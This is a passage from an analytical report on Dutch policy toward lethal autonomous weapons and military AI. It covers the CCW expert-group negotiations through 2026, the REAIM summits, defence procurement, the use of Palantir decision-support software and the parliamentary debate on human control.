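The Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons for use against people would also spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort. The Netherlands also mentions these stricter limits in its submission, but does not call for a prohibition on that basis.

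The ICRC's first proposal would outlaw weapons that might sometimes be used lawfully, so the objection that the ban is empty does not apply to it. The drawback is that, in an area where only combatants are present, it would forbid an attack that existing law may permit. The Dutch approach allows such a ban only if the weapons have no realistic lawful use. The ICRC comes close to saying they have none, since it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. The Dutch advisers had disagreed in 2021, at least about the risk to civilians.

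In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, which is closer to the third Dutch category. The organization cared less about which term states chose for that control. The draft at that time required human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons without it.

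### The Dutch chairmanship

In den Bosch chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026 while he remained the Dutch ambassador. As ambassador he had supported a treaty in 2023, but as chair he had to keep to a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In a 2025 briefing to other UN members, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he said that a legally binding instrument went beyond that mandate.

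In den Bosch gave the group a "rolling text", which he revised after each session and called his "best guess" at what the elements of an instrument could look like. Its five parts covered a working definition, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. In 2025 he proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because most states thought the necessary control depended on the situation. Delegates still had to decide what counted as human intervention. He gave the example of an operator who takes a device out of its box before use, which he thought was probably not enough.

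A group of states, in a paper for the parties' 2025 meeting (CCW (2025)), described the text as following the two-tier approach. It did resemble the Dutch submission, but In den Bosch had compiled it from the proposals of many states, so the resemblance does not prove Dutch influence. The version in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, also differed from the Dutch submission on several points. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

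| Subject | Dutch submission, April 2024 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal human input | Does not take a weapon out of the definition | Not mentioned |
| Unpredictable effects | Prohibits weapons with such a design | Prohibits use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Possibly prohibited | States "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |
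| Awareness of the area | One of the possible measures | Not mentioned |
| Stopping the weapon | Not mentioned | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar mechanisms |
| Legal form | Binding, at least for the prohibitions | Left open |

In the rolling text, the Dutch example of weapons that alter their own mission had become a recommendation. This change matters most because, of the Dutch examples, this one added most clearly to existing law. The rule on nominal input had a counterpart in an early version of the group's definition, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed, but not in the December text. The GGE on LAWS text did, however, let states keep small numbers of unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, which would largely meet the 2022 Dutch condition that the armed forces remain free to study such weapons.

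In den Bosch told Reuters that technology would overtake states if they waited (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). He also expected them to miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty. A year earlier, he had preferred extra time to a quick agreement without the main military powers. These views are compatible, but together they left him few options, because those powers could also use the extra time to weaken the text.

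### The consensus text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it kept a definition, a statement that compliance with humanitarian law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

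Several of the deletions affected points that the Netherlands had argued for as a state. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer refers to design and development, which the Netherlands, in its submission, had wanted to regulate along with use. The text covers only humanitarian law, not international law as a whole, although the Netherlands had repeatedly raised human rights law in the group. It also no longer refers to predictability and reliability, which were much of the basis for the third Dutch category, or to explainability, which the Dutch advisers had made a condition for AI in weapons.

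The definition remained fairly broad. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The United Nations transcript shows that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. In den Bosch also said that a system falls under the definition if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. On this reading, the definition covers the Harpy and probably the Goalkeeper in its automatic mode. This need not be a problem for the Dutch government as long as the definition does not itself prohibit anything.

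Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the result the next day in a post that The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reproduced. He called it an important step that the Netherlands "in its capacity as Chair" had helped shape. The post describes the Dutch role fairly and does not claim that the text matched Dutch policy.

In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference as "a monumental result". In March he had intended to leave out recommendations, but the report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records wide disagreement among states. Austria considered the text well below its expectations but wanted to start negotiations based on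 it. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. This was a majority, but the conference could act only by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference met (Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

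Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued their talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of work on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, relays these details from Politico and NPR, along with two EU diplomats' statement that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

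Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law and report back in 2028. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the deal a significant achievement but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

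It is unclear what the Netherlands argued for in its own name that week. It had called for a binding instrument in 2023 and 2024, but it was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. The Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024) for that November's CCW meeting and its 2025 General Assembly statement both support the expert group's work without repeating the call. The government may have thought that a chair who needed Russian and American consent should not also press for a treaty, but the Netherlands already held the chair when it made that call in its April 2024 submission.

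According to Stanciuc, Belgium and Ireland wanted binding rules, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The 2024 Dutch submission is closest to Belgium and Ireland on prohibitions. It does not specify whether the measures for lawful weapons should be binding, so it is also compatible with something like the French proposal.

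## Why did the Netherlands host the 2023 summit, and how do its own forces use AI?

The Geneva talks concern only weapons that select and attack targets. Armed forces also use AI to process intelligence, advise commanders and plan maintenance, and the Dutch government wanted a forum that covered these uses too. In June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren announced an international conference, which became the REAIM summit of February 2023. They believed military AI deserved a higher place on the global agenda, and they intended to raise autonomous weapons at the conference where possible, along with other subjects.

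### The summits on military AI

The Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to parliament that December. In its 2018–2019 session, parliament had asked for an international dialogue. The ministers wrote that military AI raised questions about proliferation, human judgement and compliance with humanitarian law. They also wrote that the Netherlands must not fall behind while the United States and China invest heavily, and that its coordinating role increased its diplomatic and strategic influence.

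Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, gave another reason on 28 January 2026, when two committees of the Tweede Kamer (2026) debated cyber security and military AI. No international rules deal specifically with military AI, so a government that objects to another state's use of it can appeal only to general law. Brekelmans wanted states to agree on principles so that they could confront violators and possibly impose sanctions. He was sure that opponents would ignore such agreements. His argument is therefore strongest for states that endorse the principles, but he was most worried about other states.

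States that endorsed the summit's Call to Action committed to using military AI responsibly, in accordance with international law and with appropriate human oversight. They also encouraged one another to draw up national strategies and principles. Because the Call to Action is not legally binding, it is easier to endorse than a CCW protocol, but nobody can enforce it.

The Netherlands stayed involved after 2023:

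| Date | Event | Dutch role |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First summit, The Hague | Host |
| 2023 | Global Commission on REAIM, a group of independent experts | The foreign minister launched it |
| September 2024 | Second summit, Seoul, where 61 countries signed a Blueprint for Action | Co-host with South Korea |
| Autumn 2024 | First UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | Proposed it with South Korea |
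| September 2025 | The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* | The prime minister presented it to the General Assembly |
| Autumn 2025 | Second resolution, calling for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 | Proposed it with South Korea |
| February 2026 | Third summit, A Coruña | Supported the host, Spain, together with South Korea |

Official documents disagree about the date of the third summit, in A Coruña. In answers to parliamentary questions on 19 May 2026, the new defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, stated that the Netherlands had co-hosted all the summits, "in 2023, 2024 and 2025" (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026). But the ministries' letter of December 2025 gives the dates as 4 and 5 February 2026, and Brekelmans told parliament in late January that he would attend the following week. "Co-hosted" also overstates the Dutch role in A Coruña,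 where the Netherlands and South Korea assisted Spain as former hosts.

The Blueprint for Action, which is also non-binding, covers explainability, traceability, reliability, data management and human involvement in the use of autonomous functions. The first UN resolution affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The ministries regard this work as separate from the CCW talks and complementary to them. They admitted that conflicting interests limit the prospects for international rules, and that the technology's civilian uses and rapid change make regulation harder.

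### Plans and spending

In Defence Vision 2035, published in October 2020, the Defence Ministry aimed to make the armed forces more technologically advanced and to base their operations on better information. A data science and AI strategy for 2023–2027 followed. By the end of 2025, the ministries listed that strategy and two newer ones, on digital transformation and on industry and innovation, as the framework for investing in AI.

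The cabinet of D66, VVD and CDA that took office in early 2026 has much more money to spend on defence. Its budget targets are in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Beleidsbrief Coalitieakkoord* (2026), a policy letter of 24 April. The Defence White Paper followed on 29 June. Drones and other unmanned systems are to become the standard in the armed forces, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026). Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reports a target for these systems to deliver more than half of the forces' operational effects within five years. On 2 July the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) informed parliament about several projects that contribute to this.

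| Aim | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defence spending | 2.8% of GDP, then 3.5% | This cabinet's term, then 2035 |
| Develop and produce long-range weapons with Dutch companies | Just over €150 million | 2027–2031 |
| Find new solutions with industry, especially against drones | €15 million and €30 million for the first two "challenges" | Tests in the third quarter of 2026 and the first of 2027 |
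| Develop unmanned ground systems, partly for the new tank battalion | No amount given | Talks with companies in summer 2026 |
| Build a European decision-support system | Not yet determined | Basic version by mid-2028 |

The long-range weapons programme costs about €30 million a year, much less than the €1.1 billion that the ministry has made available for strategic cooperation with industry. A special army unit will test and use the weapons. The ministry also chose a Dutch company, Intelic, as its partner to develop software for operating drones on the battlefield, because it wants to keep the knowledge and technology in the Netherlands.

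An unmanned weapon is not necessarily autonomous, since a soldier may steer it remotely and choose every target. The goals for unmanned systems therefore show little about how many weapons will choose their own targets. In its letter of 2 July, the ministry did not specify how much autonomy the long-range weapons would have or what human control they would require. Its April letter gave three reasons for preferring unmanned systems: lower risks for soldiers, faster and more effective action, and the ability to keep fighting for longer. The first and third do not require a weapon to choose targets, but the wish for speed could push the ministry towards weapons that do.

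The White Paper closely links unmanned warfare and digitalisation, according to NL Times' *Dutch military to expand drone warfare across all forces* (2026). More drones and sensors produce more data than staff can read, and the forces already rely on AI to handle it.

### Decision-support software and Palantir

An AI decision-support system analyses data and advises commanders but does not apply force. In a letter of 29 June 2026 explaining the ministry's policy on such systems, Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, called them the backbone of every mission (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026). He argued that processing large amounts of data quickly gives a decisive lead over opponents.

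The Dutch forces use software from Palantir, the American company that dominates the market. In the January debate, the D66 member Belhirch pointed out that Palantir is deeply embedded in the American government, which also uses its software for deportations. She asked who owns the Dutch data and analyses that Palantir processes, and whether the Dutch government had an exit strategy.

Boswijk answered with a two-track policy. The main track is a European system, and the ministry expects a working basis for it by mid-2028. In June 2026 the ministry was still working out the technical building blocks, assessing European alternatives and discussing a joint development plan with Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Norway. On the second track, the forces keep using Palantir until the new system works and then phase Palantir out gradually, though Boswijk gave no final date. Mid-2028 looks ambitious,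 since the ministry had settled on neither a budget nor a supplier two years beforehand.

The ministry has introduced three safeguards for the meantime:

| Safeguard | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and the required security clearance may access the network | The network, against spying or foreign pressure through staff |
| All data stay under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud, and none go to a data centre abroad | Dutch control of the data |
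| Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as usage statistics and records of where data came from | The secrecy of operations and of the data themselves |

These measures answer much of Belhirch's question about data. They do less to reduce dependence on Palantir, because the forces presumably still need the company to maintain and update the software. The European system is meant to solve that problem.

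The three safeguards restrict what Palantir's employees can see and do. They do not protect the judgement of the Dutch officer who uses the software. If it ranks twenty possible targets and an officer has a few minutes to approve the list, the officer may accept the ranking without examining the evidence, and this would not breach any of the safeguards. A European system could cause the same problem. The principles that Boswijk named for the policy include legal sovereignty, open standards and control of data, which all concern independence from suppliers.

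This gap matters because Dutch policy places human control in the decisions made before an attack. In 2015 the advisers relied on people to choose targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. Decision-support software can influence each of those steps. The officer remains legally responsible, but has less basis for an independent judgement if the software has already selected and interpreted the information.

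The Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon partly addresses this problem because it does not count human input that is "merely nominal". If software chose the targets, an officer approved them without real consideration and a drone then attacked, the combination might count as an autonomous weapon. But outsiders would find this hard to establish, and the definition would not cover software that advises the crew of an ordinary aircraft.

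Hoekstra and Ollongren had already accepted in 2022 that the models and data behind partially autonomous weapons must be traceable and explainable at all times, and that it must be clear where people exercise control and who is responsible for what. The ministry may buy commercial applications only if they meet its frameworks and guidelines. These requirements would protect human judgement better than the three safeguards do if they were applied to decision-support software. Boswijk did not mention them in his letter or report whether Palantir's software meets them.

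### Legal review and rules for buying AI

The Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW) carries out Article 36 reviews for the Netherlands. According to Hoekstra and Ollongren, it examines new means and methods of warfare, and the minister of defence decides whether to approve them.

The committee publishes its advice online unless commercial confidentiality or operational considerations prevent it, so outsiders can check some of its reasoning, but perhaps not for the newest and most sensitive weapons. In 2022 the ministers promised to explore giving the committee a basis in law. They rejected the advisers' proposal that the committee also coordinate talks with companies and researchers, because they thought this would obscure its legal task.

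AI complicates the committee's work because it is debatable whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. The software applies no force, but it may influence which targets a commander attacks. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not address this question. If such software falls outside the review, the forces can introduce it without the legal check that a new rifle would need.

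The other difficulty is that AI weapons change after purchase. The Dutch Ministry of Defence now asks companies for an operational effect rather than a specific drone, and works with them for years while they improve the product. This suits a war in which jamming methods and drones change quickly, but a weapon that the committee has approved may recognise targets differently after an update. In its letter of 2 July, the ministry mentioned milestones for the companies' progress but not when a modified weapon would need another legal review.

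In May 2026, the government told Jagtenberg and colleagues that the ministry planned technical measures to check the output of AI models before operational use, for instance in a simulation. Most of the training data came from the ministry itself, but suitable military data was scarce, so it was also considering synthetic data. The ministry endorsed NATO's principles for responsible AI and was developing a process for buying AI responsibly. It was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI, four years after Hoekstra and Ollongren had described similar research.

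A simulation can show whether software finds the right vehicles under conditions the testers anticipated. It tests human judgement less well, because staff who know they are in an exercise may question the software's advice more than they would in combat.

AI bought from allies may also not meet Dutch or European standards. The Netherlands is taking part in an American programme for unmanned combat aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, to gain knowledge during testing and development. In Jagtenberg and Boswijk (2026), another exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, the D66 member Jagtenberg asked what would happen if the aircraft's AI did not meet those standards. Boswijk replied that the programme uses an open software architecture, so the ministry could develop its own software with Dutch and European partners. He gave no budget or deadline for doing so and did not specify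 the standards.

Parliament's defence committee returned to the subject on 24 September 2026, asking the government to explain in writing how it deals with risks, including those concerning safety and legal responsibility, when it develops, buys and uses unmanned systems. The government replied on 15 October with the Ministry of Defence's *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026). The request covered development, purchase and use together, whereas earlier letters had mostly dealt with weapons law, industrial policy and Palantir separately.

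### The VVD's warning against naivety

Some members of parliament feared that concern about human control would leave the Netherlands behind. In the January debate, Erkens of the conservative-liberal VVD called the focus on human control commendable but warned against naivety. Russia and Ukraine were both using AI to guide loitering munitions in the final phase of flight, so that jamming would not stop them. He saw a trend towards automating the choice of targets and other battlefield decisions. He noted that the German company Helsing had warned that swarms able to decide faster than any human might exist within months. He asked whether the government was restricting its own companies unnecessarily while Russia accepted no such limits.

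If an operator chooses a tank and a guided munition's software only completes the flight, a person has still selected the target. The weapon would probably not be autonomous under the Dutch definition, although the operator may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost. A swarm that chooses its own targets would be autonomous. The guided munitions in Ukraine therefore support investment in better guidance, but they are weak evidence that the Netherlands must let machines select targets.

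Brekelmans agreed with Erkens that international rules should not restrict the Netherlands so much that it falls behind its opponents. He also said that no specific legislation currently held Dutch companies back more than companies in opposing countries. If so, Erkens's concern applies mainly to rules that states might agree in future. The Dutch two-tier approach would not necessarily prohibit swarms if people could predict and control their effects.

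Van Lanschot of the Christian Democrats (CDA) took a stricter position, saying that AI must never completely replace human judgement, above all in matters of life and death, and that there must be a "human in the loop". Taken literally, that phrase would require a person to select or approve each target, which the Goalkeeper's automatic mode does not require. Government policy allows people to exercise part of their control beforehand.

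Brekelmans's test for international rules also has a weakness, because a policy that only avoids falling behind sets no minimum for human control. Almost any such control takes time, so an opponent that gives it up can make it look like a disadvantage. The CDA's demand sets a minimum, but one that might leave a ship defenceless against a fast missile. The two parties now run the Defence Ministry together, with Yeşilgöz-Zegerius of the VVD as minister and Boswijk of the CDA as state secretary.
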